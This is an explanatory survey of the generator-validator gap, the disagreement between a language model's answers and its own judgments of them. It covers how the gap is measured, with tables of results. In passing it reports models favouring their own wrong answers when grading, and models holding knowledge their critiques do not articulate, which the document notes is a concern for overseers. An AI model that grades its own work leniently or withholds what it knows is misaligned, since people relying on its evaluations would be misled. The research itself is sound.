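# The generator-validator gap in language models, and whether ranking-based training closes it

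## What is the generator-validator gap?

A language model can answer a question and then, when asked in a second prompt whether that answer is correct, reply that it is not. Researchers call this disagreement the generator-validator gap. The generator is the model when prompted to produce an answer, and the validator is the same model, with the same weights, when prompted to judge whether a given answer is correct. Some papers call the validator a discriminator, verifier or evaluator.

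Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. So the model has a score for every possible answer to a prompt, including answers it would almost never produce.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses one template to query the model as a generator and another to query it as a validator. The generator template turns the word "poodle" into the unfinished sentence "A poodle is a kind of", and the generator's score for "mammal" is the probability of that word as the continuation. The validator template combines the word and a candidate answer into a yes-or-no question, "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" The validator's score depends on how the model divides its probability between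 Yes and No, which in practice take up most of it. The candidate can be any string, whether or not the model wrote it.

The two scores can disagree. The model computes each from a different piece of text, and the first prompt allows any string as an answer while the second allows only two words.

### Disagreement in both directions

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but answered "7+8=15, True or False" with "False". Similarly, when Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, is given the prompt "Complete the sentence: Olives are a kind of", its most likely next token is "fruit", but it answers "No" to "Do you think olives are fruit?" In both cases the generator is right and the validator is wrong, but a user who did not already know the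 answer could not tell which was right.

The generator can also be the one in error. When asked whether poodles are mammals, Gemma-2-2B gives Yes a higher probability than No, but it gives "mammal" a rather low probability as the completion of "A poodle is a kind of". When Rodriguez and colleagues ranked all their examples by generator score, this one came 554th, below others that received a strong Yes from the validator.

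I would not put the poodle on a level with the olives, though.

The olive answers contradict each other, but a low score for "mammal" may only mean that most people would finish the sentence with "dog". *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the earlier paper, with which it shares three authors. Asked what it is called when blood flow to the heart is suddenly blocked, a good validator should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but it would be odd to expect a generator to give both a high probability, because one term is far more common. Helium and oganesson are both correct examples of a noble gas, but few generators will offer them equally often. A generator's score depends on both whether an answer is correct and how common it is as a string, so some of the mismatch between the generator's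 and validator's scores is not a fault in the model.

Longer answers show the same mixture. One task in the 2026 paper, taken from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, is to rewrite a sentence as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A short email with too few placeholders got a high generator score but failed validation. Another email followed the instruction and passed, but got a lower generator score. The validator is right here, and the first email seems to have got a higher generator score partly because it is short, generic and close to the wording of the prompt.

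### Where models judge their own work

These contradictions matter because developers rely on the validator in several ways. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries, including the models' own, to help human evaluators notice problems they had missed. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, has a model criticise its own responses against a set of written principles, and such AI feedback can replace human ratings. In self-rewarding training, a model's scores for its own answers determine what it learns from next. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the general loop, in which a model writes many answers, checks them itself, and is trained further on those that pass. Models also grade other models' work. For instance, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre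 (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to compare answers with the known truth. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses the probability a model assigns to "True" when judging its own answer as a measure of confidence in that answer. Even if training can bring the generator and validator into closer agreement, that may not improve any of these uses.

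### Inconsistency and difference in skill

The generation-verification gap, a different quantity with a similar name, is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers "Is Paris the capital of France?" more accurately than "What is the capital of France?" For some problems, there is a mathematical reason to expect this gap. For example, a large sudoku grid can take a long search to fill in, but only a quick pass over its rows, columns and boxes to check.

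To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sample 128 answers to each question, have the model score every answer, and keep those that score well. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-2 was right in 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering by its own scores raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't even check a grid. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model that lacks a fact can neither state nor recognise it.

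That reasoning looks too strong given later results. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from 2013, and it was right half the time. When they gave it a score to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. The two experiments used very different models. Song and colleagues also had each model check its own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the scores themselves. Models may well find it easier to recognise other people's errors than their own.

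You need the right answers to measure a model's skill, but not to measure its consistency. If a model contradicts itself about 7+8, you can see that without knowing the sum. Because consistency doesn't depend on correctness, a gap in skill can occur without a gap in consistency, and vice versa.

Alpaca-30B, an open model tuned to follow instructions, had nearly equal scores as generator and validator but was still inconsistent. In the question-answering test of Li and colleagues, it scored 66.3% as generator and 65.4% as validator, yet the validator agreed with the generator's answer only 79.9% of the time. The two scores are only loosely comparable, because the first counts exact matches among free answers and the second counts choices between two options, where guessing already earns 50%. But even on a common scale, the two roles could score the same and still disagree, because they could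 make equally many mistakes on different questions.

The clearest example of the reverse case, a difference in skill with no inconsistency, uses no validator prompt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a generation-verification gap as positive when some procedure for choosing among several of a model's answers is right more often than a single answer. Taking the most frequent answer is one such procedure, and it produced a positive gap on three of the paper's test datasets. This vote cannot contradict the generator's order of preference, because it infers that order from a sample of the generator's own answers.

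In practice the two gaps often occur together, and then disagreement between the generator and the validator can be useful. Suppose GPT 5.4 checked its own basketball scores as accurately as it checked the ones it was given. Out of 100 answers, it would get 50 right and 50 wrong, then accept 40 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. It would be very inconsistent, rejecting 54 of its own answers, but 44 of those rejections would be correct.

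That assumption is probably too generous to the models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them where each answer came from. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each model's errors were. Accepting its own wrong answer is the opposite of ChatGPT's failure with 7+8, and it would count as a success in a simple tally of how often a model's answers and judgments agree.

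Papers do not consistently distinguish the terms "generation-verification gap" and "generator-validator gap". Davidson and colleagues shorten the first to "GV-gap", and *RankAlign* shortens the second to "G-V gap". *UQ* (2025), a benchmark built from unsolved questions, uses "generator-validator gap" for the difference in skill between generating and validating answers, and finds that this difference widens, somewhat noisily, as models become more capable. That finding does not imply that more capable models contradict themselves more.

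### From discriminators to rankings

Researchers first studied the gap as a difference in skill. Saunders and colleagues, who credit Alex Gray with the name "generator-discriminator gap", compared a model's ability to write an answer, to tell whether an answer has flaws, and to describe a flaw. To put these abilities on one scale, they compared the average quality of the model's answers with the quality of the answer picked from a pair, either by the discriminator or by how severe the flaws in the model's critiques were. The discriminator's picks were better than the average answer wherever the model could do the task at all. On summaries, they were also better than the critique-based picks, and that margin was no smaller in larger models.

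Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not articulate, which is a concern for any overseer who relies on the critiques. They also suggested a less troubling explanation, that the discriminator may recognise the style of particular human writers and guess which of them tend to write flawed summaries. In either case, they welcomed a discriminator better than its generator because it gave a signal for improving the answers.

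Li and colleagues treated disagreement between the generator and validator as a defect. They argued that users mostly interact with a model as a generator, while training from human feedback relies on validator-style judgements, and that a model that contradicts itself between the two roles erodes trust in both. They called the desired property GV-consistency and measured it as the share of a model's own answers on which the validator agrees with the generator. They noted that consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since both roles can make the same mistake.

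In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues objected that this count covers only the answers a model gives, so it can miss disagreements about other candidates. A model that serves as a judge has to assess answers from any source, including ones it would seldom write, so they asked for agreement over the whole set of candidates. A yes-or-no criterion is awkward here because, when a model spreads its probability over several answers, it is unclear which of them the validator should accept. An ordering avoids this problem by requiring the validator to be more confident in one candidate than another whenever the generator scores it higher.

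## How is the gap measured?

The simplest way to measure the gap is to have a model answer a question, paste its answer into a validator prompt, and record whether the model outputs Yes. Li and colleagues call the share of Yes outputs naive consistency, because a model that outputs Yes to every validator prompt scores 100%.

### Closing the loophole

To keep a validator from appearing consistent by always replying True, Li and colleagues asked the generator for both correct and incorrect answers to arithmetic problems. Given 89541 − 9374, for instance, a model might offer 80167 as a correct answer and 98815 as an incorrect one. The validator then judges an answer without being told which kind was requested. Let r be 1 if the generator was asked for a correct answer and −1 if it was asked for an incorrect one, and let v be 1 if the validator replies True and −1 if it replies False. The model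 is consistent on that example when r = v, so a validator that always replies True agrees with the generator only half the time.

For trivia, the validator prompt is a choice between two options. The model first writes one correct and one misleading answer to a question such as "What is Bruce Willis' real first name?" If it writes Walter and John, it is then given both names as options A and B in random order, and it is consistent if it picks the one it offered as correct. Always picking A would score 50%. In another task, the model rewrites a sentence, for example to make it more humorous, and the validator chooses between the rewrite and the original.

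With either method chance is 50%, so a score of 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect consistency.

Both methods also change what the agreement rate measures. Asking for an incorrect answer tests whether a model can produce an error on request, and such an error may be easier to detect than one it makes when asked for a correct answer. Some models don't follow these instructions. Li and colleagues reported no scores for OpenAI's GPT models on a task that calls for harmless and harmful replies to a harmful question, because those models gave the same stock reply to everything. In the two-option version, the validator only has to prefer the generator's answer to the alternative. A model that would judge both names wrong for Bruce Willis would still have to pick one, and might be counted as consistent.

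When the right answers are known, another way to deal with a validator that always says Yes is to subtract the accuracy it would get by always giving the more common verdict, as Davidson and colleagues do. If 10% of the answers are wrong, accepting everything is right 90% of the time, so a validator has to beat 90% to be useful. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true basketball scores and rejected 88% of false ones. With 10% false scores, it would be right 80.8% of the time, about 9 points worse than accepting everything. With an even mix, it would be right 84% of the time, 34 points better. The correction applies to the validator's skill, but the naive agreement rate depends on the mix of answers in the same way.

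### From verdicts to scores

Rodriguez and colleagues express the generator's and the validator's scores for a candidate answer as log-odds.

For the validator, they add up the probabilities of four spellings of Yes (with and without a capital letter, with and without a space in front), do the same for No, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

validator log-odds = log [ P(Yes tokens) / P(No tokens) ]

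If the Yes tokens have 80% of the probability and the No tokens have 10%, the validator log-odds are log 8, or about 2.1. Log-odds of zero mean that Yes and No are equally probable.

For the generator, the score depends on the probability p that the model gives to the first token of the candidate answer after the generator prompt:

generator log-odds = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

Even correct answers often have generator log-odds below zero, because many other words could come next. For example, a first token with a probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Requiring the generator and validator scores to be equal, or even to have the same sign, would therefore make little sense.

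Rodriguez and colleagues defend the shortcut of using only the first token by arguing that it is highly informative in most cases. But it can't distinguish answers that begin with the same word. For example, their dataset of objects and categories includes "kitchen equipment" and "kitchen tool", which get the same generator score for any given object, while the validator takes the whole phrase as input.

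With a generator score g and a validator score v for every pair of question and candidate, they compute the Pearson correlation:

ρ = Σ (g − mean g)(v − mean v) / √[ Σ (g − mean g)² × Σ (v − mean v)² ]

The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Papers on the gap usually multiply it by 100, so 0.55 appears as 55.

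### Pooling right and wrong answers

The correlation over all candidates can be high even if the generator and validator agree only in scoring correct answers above incorrect ones. In a hypothetical example, four correct candidates have generator log-odds of −1 or −3 and validator log-odds of 3 or 1, with one candidate for each combination. Four incorrect candidates have generator log-odds of −5 or −7 and validator log-odds of −1 or −3, again with one for each combination. The correlation is zero within each group but 0.8 over all eight candidates, because the correct group has higher log-odds on both scales.

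Rodriguez and colleagues report separate correlations over all examples, the positive (correct) examples, and the negative (incorrect) examples. The three can move in different directions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on correct answers about categories (for example, that a poodle is a mammal) and tested it on words that never appeared in training. The correlation over all examples rose from 75.9 to 82.2, while the correlation over the correct examples fell from 53.0 to 4.0.

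The measured gap also depends on the choice of wrong answers. As Davidson and colleagues point out, Banana is much easier to reject than London as the capital of France. One of the datasets in *RankAlign* is SWORDS, where the task is to decide whether one word can replace another in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning. Human annotators had rated many substitutes for each word, and Rodriguez and colleagues kept only the best-rated as the positive example and the worst-rated as the negative. Leaving out the borderline cases makes right and wrong answers easier to separate, which probably raises the correlation over all examples.

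Two of the datasets contain no wrong answers: TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and LAMBADA, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Their correlations can only be computed over positive examples, so comparing them with an overall correlation from a dataset that has both correct and wrong answers is misleading.

### Checks on accuracy

A model could become more consistent by getting worse at generating or validating, so Rodriguez and colleagues also track its accuracy at each.

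Rodriguez and colleagues evaluate the validator with AUROC wherever a dataset has both right and wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 50% as chance. They chose it because some training methods shift all the validator's scores at once. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if training lowers every score by the same amount.

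On TriviaQA and LAMBADA, where AUROC can't be computed, the metric is recall at threshold 0, the share of correct answers whose validator log-odds are above zero. This metric has the same loophole as the naive agreement rate. A validator that accepts everything scores 100%, and the datasets contain no wrong answers to test it on. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised Gemma-2-2B's recall on TriviaQA from 63.7% to 99.9%, but every validator example in that training had Yes as its target, so the model may have learned little more than to say Yes.

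Accuracy at rank 100 evaluates the generator by using its ranking of next tokens as a classifier. A candidate counts as accepted if it is among the 100 most likely continuations and as rejected otherwise, and the score is the share of candidates for which this decision matches the label. On a balanced dataset, a generator scores 50% if it ranks either all or none of the candidates in the top 100.

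Mean reciprocal rank can distinguish these two failures. The most likely continuation has a reciprocal rank of 1, the second 1/2, and the twentieth 1/20. The measure is the average over a set of candidates, so three correct answers at those ranks score about 0.52. Rodriguez and colleagues compute it separately for correct answers, where higher is better, and for incorrect answers, where lower is better, and multiply it by 100. It mostly reflects ranks near the top of the list, so an answer that moves from rank 200 to rank 100 adds almost nothing to the score.

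After Gemma-2-2B was fine-tuned on correct answers about categories, those answers moved close to the top of its ranking, and their mean reciprocal rank rose from 19.4 to 72.7. Yet accuracy at rank 100 fell from 83.7% to 52.3%, apparently because many incorrect answers also moved into the top 100. The mean reciprocal rank of incorrect answers rose from 1.6 to 11.0. Judged by accuracy at rank 100 alone, the generator would seem to have broken down.

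### Agreement without correlation, and the reverse

A model can score perfectly on the naive agreement rate and badly on correlation, or the reverse. Take five questions with one candidate answer each. Suppose the model wrote only the candidate with the highest generator score. (The candidates can't all belong to one question, because generator log-odds of 2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 88% and 50%, which add up to more than 100%.) The table gives two possible sets of validator scores.

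| | Model's own answer | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Candidate 5 | Correlation with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator log-odds | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | |
| Lenient validator | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 3 | −0.31 |
| Strict validator | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 | −9 | 1.00 |

The lenient validator accepts the model's own answer, so the naive agreement rate shows no problem. But this validator gives its highest score to the candidate that the generator scores lowest. The generator's scores have a mean of −2 and the lenient validator's a mean of 0.2. The products of the paired deviations from these means sum to −10. Dividing by √(40 × 26.8), about 32.7, gives a correlation of −0.31.

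The strict validator's scores are the generator's scores minus 3. Subtracting a constant shifts the mean by the same amount as every score, so the deviations from the mean don't change and the correlation is 1. But every score is below zero, so the validator rejects all five candidates, including the answer the model just gave.

The concordance correlation is a stricter statistic that also penalises a difference between the two means. It would give the strict validator 0.64. But a generator's low scores for correct answers can be justified, so this penalty would often be unwarranted.

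*RankAlign* argues that the generator and validator should agree on the order of candidates, but Pearson correlation measures how closely their scores fit a straight line. If the validator's scores were 9, 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, it would order the five candidates exactly as the generator does, but the correlation would be only 0.8.

The experiments produced something close to the strict validator. After Rodriguez and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with RankAlign on TriviaQA, the correlation between its generator and validator scores rose from 19.3 to 65.4, while its recall at threshold 0 fell from 64.3% to 0. The validator followed the generator much more closely than before, but it rejected every answer in the test set, all of which were correct. A developer could lower the threshold, but would need some labelled wrong answers to know where to put it.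 Because the test set has no wrong answers, it also can't show whether this validator would still have scored them below the right ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues compared the two measures directly for consistency fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples where its generator and validator agree. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Dataset | Agreement before (%) | Agreement after (%) | Correlation before | Correlation after |
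|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 92.7 | 81.2 | 76.4 | 73.0 |
| SWORDS | 41.5 | 93.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| LAMBADA (correct answers only) | 90.5 | 100 | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| TriviaQA (correct answers only) | 80.9 | 99.9 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

On SWORDS, the agreement rate more than doubled while the correlation fell slightly. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate gives a limited view of consistency.

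The agreement rate in this comparison is the naive one, though. They credit the measure to Li and colleagues, but they computed the share of the model's own answers to which the validator says Yes, without requesting incorrect answers or shuffling the options. A validator that had only become more likely to say Yes would produce the same increase. The actual validator's AUROC on SWORDS fell from 86.1% to 83.7%, so it had not become better at telling good substitutes from bad ones. Better answers from the generator may explain some of the increase, since the mean reciprocal rank of correct answers rose from 17.9 to 31.0. The result is a good reason to distrust the naive rate, but much weaker evidence against the randomised version that Li and colleagues proposed.

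Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern without any training. It accepted only 5% of its own answers on the categories dataset, but the correlation between its generator and validator scores over the dataset's candidates was 78.5, slightly higher than Gemma's.

### Correlation within one prompt

All these figures are correlations over candidates pooled from many questions, so they reflect differences between questions as well as differences between answers to the same question. If a question has many good answers, its candidates tend to get low generator scores but not low validator scores.

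Pooling candidates from different prompts can hide agreement between the generator and validator. Suppose one prompt asks for an example of a noble gas, and three candidates have generator log-odds of −6, −8 and −10 and validator log-odds of 5, 3 and 1. Another prompt has a single right answer, and its three candidates have generator log-odds of −1, −3 and −5 and validator log-odds of 2, 0 and −2. Both sets of scores put each prompt's candidates in the same order, and the correlation within each prompt is 1, but the correlation over all six candidates is about −0.16. Pooling can also produce a high correlation just because both scores are higher on some prompts than on others.

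In their 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues compute every measure separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. They score the whole answer instead of its first token by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, because in some tasks the answer is an email or a Python function. Long answers tend to score low on this sum whether or not they are correct, which is one reason the paper also reports scores corrected for how common an answer is as a string.

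They introduce the generator's AUROC as their main measure. It is the probability that the generator scores a correct answer to a prompt above an incorrect answer to the same prompt. On the request for an email with at least ten placeholders, the uncorrected scores of Gemma-2-9b-it, a larger Gemma model, had a generator AUROC of 43.1%, slightly worse than chance, and a correlation of −0.24 with the validator. For the validator, they report both AUROC and accuracy at threshold 0. Since all their datasets contain right and wrong answers, accuracy would reveal a validator that had started to accept or reject everything.

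Computing correlations within each prompt requires many candidates per prompt, which the older datasets mostly lack. SWORDS, as used in *RankAlign*, has two candidates for each word in context, and a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore could not rescore the earlier results, so they ran their own implementation of RankAlign on new datasets. As a result, correlations from the two papers are not comparable. The new averages also use fewer prompts, with 20 in the instruction-following test and 10 in the test on categories. In the instruction-following test, the standard errors of the trained models' correlations are roughly 4 to 7 points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

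Averaging over prompts does not remove the effect of pooling right and wrong answers. The 2026 paper doesn't report separate correlations for correct and incorrect candidates, so a model can still get a high correlation if its generator and validator both separate the two groups but don't agree on the ranking within either one. This is less of a problem for Rodriguez and colleagues than it was in *RankAlign*, because they now want the validator to be nearly certain of every correct answer, which leaves little order among those answers for the generator to match.

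## How large is the gap, and where does it appear?

When Li and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in June 2023, each model's validator disagreed with its generator on 21% to 24% of the examples. Guessing would score 50% on their measure, the randomised agreement rate, so these models were only a little more than halfway from guessing to perfect consistency. Alpaca-30B was much less consistent. The table gives the agreement rates in per cent.

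| Task | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 92.6 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Trivia | 89.6 | 86.9 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Persona | 79.6 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Planning arithmetic | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

Over the five tasks that all four models share, Alpaca's average is 61.5%.

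Among the OpenAI models, scores varied more by task than by model. All three scored above 85% on trivia and on rewriting a sentence in a given style, while none scored above 66% on planning arithmetic. GPT-4 led on trivia and style but was close to chance on the persona task.

In the persona task, the model writes in character on a subject that conflicts with the character's beliefs. For example, an advocate of gun control writes about the benefits of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms in the United States. The validator then decides whether that persona or a supporter of the amendment is more likely to have written the text. In the example Li and colleagues print, the generator praised the right to bear arms, and the validator picked the supporter. The validator was right, because the generator had not written in character, but the result still counts as an inconsistency.

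Planning arithmetic has a similar imbalance. Given 4×19 + 3×11 = 109, the model must change one number on the left so that the result is 52, for example by changing the 4 to a 1. The model has to search for a correct change but can check one with a simple sum. When Li and colleagues prompted Alpaca to reason step by step, its agreement rate on this task rose from 50.2% to 71.2%. Its validator was then right 97% of the time, while its generator found a correct change only 44% of the time. A perfect validator would have raised the agreement rate only to about 72%, because half the requests are for a correct change, which the generator finds 44% of the time, and half are for an incorrect one, which is easy to produce. Nearly all the remaining disagreement therefore seems to come from the generator.

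### Correlations in small open models

Rodriguez and colleagues measured log-odds correlations on four datasets, using much smaller models. The first dataset tests hypernymy, the relation between a word and a category it belongs to, such as bee and insect. The words come from THINGS, a database of object concepts. The pairs use only 44 categories, and half of them are wrong matches, some more obviously than others. The second dataset, SWORDS, covers word substitutes. For LAMBADA, the models had to predict a missing word using the whole passage, not just the last sentence. For TriviaQA, they had to answer questions from memory.

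These are the correlations before any training:

| Dataset | Gemma-2-2B, all examples | Gemma-2-2B, correct answers only | Llama-3.2-3B, all examples | Llama-3.2-3B, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 76.4 | 54.8 | 78.5 | 55.7 |
| SWORDS | 58.4 | 32.8 | 53.8 | 27.0 |
| LAMBADA | – | 6.1 | – | 9.3 |
| TriviaQA | – | 19.4 | – | 13.0 |

LAMBADA has no wrong answers, so Gemma's correlation of 6.1 there should be compared with its 54.8 for correct answers on categories, not with the 76.4. The difference is still large. The generator's scores account for about 30% of the variance in the validator's scores on categories, under 4% on TriviaQA and under 1% on LAMBADA.

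Gemma doesn't often contradict itself on LAMBADA, though. Its generator almost always placed the right word among the 100 most likely continuations, usually at or near the top, and its validator accepted 90.8% of the right words. When both are nearly always right, a correlation over correct answers mostly reflects which correct answers the model is most confident in. The generator and validator disagree about that, but this is a much milder fault than rejecting a correct answer, such as denying that olives are fruit.

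The wording of the prompts also changes the size of the gap. On categories, Gemma's correlation was 76.4 when the generator prompt was "Complete the sentence: bees are a kind of" and the validator prompt was "Do you think bees are insects?" It fell to 68.4 when the generator prompt was "I love bees and other" and the validator prompt began "In your view". It was 53.6 with a third pair, in which the generator had to continue a teacher's remark that "contrary to appearances, bees are actually" and the validator had to say what it believed "deep down in your bones". The third generator prompt strongly suggests a surprising answer, so a low score for "insects" would be reasonable. Still, wording alone lowered the correlation by 23 points, so a single correlation can't represent a model's gap on a task.

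Instruction tuning made no consistent difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a correlation of 49.7 on SWORDS, slightly lower than the base model, and 19.3 on TriviaQA, slightly higher.

The naive agreement rates that Rodriguez and colleagues report for Llama-3.2-3B are hard to believe. They suggest a far larger gap, with the model accepting only 3.3% of its own answers on TriviaQA. Yet its validator gave Yes a higher probability than No for every correct answer in the test set, and many of the model's own answers must have been correct, since the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answers was 47.3. Perhaps the model often began its reply with some other word, and the count treated this as a rejection.

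All these correlations come from open models. Computing one requires the probability of every candidate, including those the model would almost never write, and a service that returns only text does not provide these probabilities. Sampling is a poor substitute, because an answer with a probability of 1% appears about once in 100 attempts, and many candidates are far less likely. The evidence for large commercial models is mainly agreement rates like those from 2023 and tests that compare accuracy at producing answers with accuracy at checking them.

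### Writing an answer and choosing one

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and inference. Each model wrote responses and, separately, tried to pick the correct response from a list. Crowdworkers did the picking task too. They also judged the writing, both the models' responses and the human-written ones already in the datasets. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at picking, and on seven of those, both models did.

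This finding is about models relative to people. A model could be better at picking than at writing and still fit the pattern, as long as people who write equally well are even better at picking. A wrong pick also doesn't contradict anything the model wrote, because the correct option came from the dataset.

The difficulty of the wrong options mattered a great deal. In a summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the others were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate with both kinds.

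Another experiment in the paper came closer to testing for self-contradiction by asking models questions about text they had just produced. West and colleagues report frequent errors. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not test this.

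Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, objected that the correct option in such a list may be an answer the model would never have produced. They therefore had each model answer a question several times, then showed it all its answers together and asked it to choose the best one. The generation score was the score of one answer picked at random, and the discrimination score was the score of the answer the model chose. If the model can recognise its better answers, the discrimination score should be higher.

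Jiang and colleagues tested whether language models could pick out the better of their own answers. They ran 56 experiments with models from Phi-3-mini to GPT-4-turbo on maths problems, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and instruction following. In 54 of them, the chosen answers were not significantly better than random ones. The two exceptions were both on trivia, where LLaMA-2-70B scored 53.2% with random answers and 56.4% with chosen ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo also made a small gain. The stronger LLaMA-3-70B gained about one percentage point on maths and on trivia. LLaMA-2-7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia, a loss that choosing at random could not explain. Either it preferred its worse answers or it often failed to name a choice, which Jiang and colleagues scored as if it had chosen the worst.

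The instruction-following test had only 160 prompts, so a lack of significance there means little. Sample size is a weaker objection for the trivia test, which had nearly 18,000 questions. A better objection is that the sampling favoured answers the model found highly probable, so many lists probably contained the same answer several times, and even a good judge gains nothing by choosing among identical answers.

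### Facts that models can check but not recall

Checking looks much easier when the answers come from outside the model. Davidson and colleagues tested three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 on facts from 2002 to 2024. They used basketball scores, closing values of the S&P 500 share index (which the press covers heavily), and winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery (which few people write about afterwards). For each fact, the model answered a direct question and judged both the true value and a slightly altered one, such as a basketball score off by one to ten points.

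The table gives percentages averaged over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The checking score is the mean of the last two columns.

| Model | Producing | Checking | True values accepted | False values rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 63 | 71 | 54 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 39 | 49 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
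| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 89 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 78 | 56 |

Every model scored higher at checking than at producing, but random guessing would score 50% at checking and almost nothing at producing. Davidson and colleagues subtract the producing score from the checking score and conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models, growing from 28 points in GPT 5.4 to 39 in Nano. But Nano scored 39% at checking, which is worse than guessing, and zero at producing. The smaller OpenAI models are also worse at checking. GPT 5.4 scored 23 points above chance, Mini 13 above, and Nano 11 below.

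Nano got zero partly because it declined most requests to state the less publicised facts. None of the models ever declined to judge a statement, so Nano could decline to give a user a score and then give a firm verdict on a statement of that same score.

The gap depends heavily on how much people have written about a fact. The models could neither produce nor check the most obscure facts, which were mostly older. With more coverage they could check facts but not produce them, and with even more they could do both. Share prices reached this last stage earliest and basketball scores later, while lottery numbers never fully reached it.

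Davidson and colleagues use this pattern to explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia. If those facts are well known, models may have learned both to state and to recognise them. But that explanation fits poorly with the trivia results of Jiang and colleagues. LLaMA-3-70B answered only 64% of their questions correctly, which suggests it had not mastered the facts, yet it gained just one point by choosing among its answers. The small gaps may have more to do with the fact that both experiments had models judge their own answers.

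More reasoning did not help models recall facts. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, no model's producing score changed by more than about a point, and GPT 5.4's checking score rose only from 73% to 75%. The extra reasoning made the OpenAI models more likely to accept values, whether true or false. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true values instead of 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones instead of 54%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead accepted fewer true values and rejected more false ones.

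As in the summarising task, some wrong answers were much harder to reject than others. Models were more likely to accept a false claim about a song's place in the Billboard Hot 100 if the song had held that place in the previous or following week than if it was a random song from the top ten.

Davidson and colleagues produced a more extreme version of this error in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models generally learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it before the ability to confirm it. When the training text replaced an old answer with a new one, the generator switched to the new answer but the validator still accepted both, which is a generator-validator gap in the strict sense.

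Some verdicts on the commercial models' facts may not reflect knowledge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that one set of lottery numbers was probably a made-up test because it was so specific.

### Hard problems and strong generators

A model that has forgotten a lottery number cannot recover it by reasoning, but it can check a proof or a calculation that way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this kind of checking with 14 open models and GPT-4o. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged a sample of solutions from all 15 models, so most of them were not its own. It wrote out its reasoning before giving each verdict.

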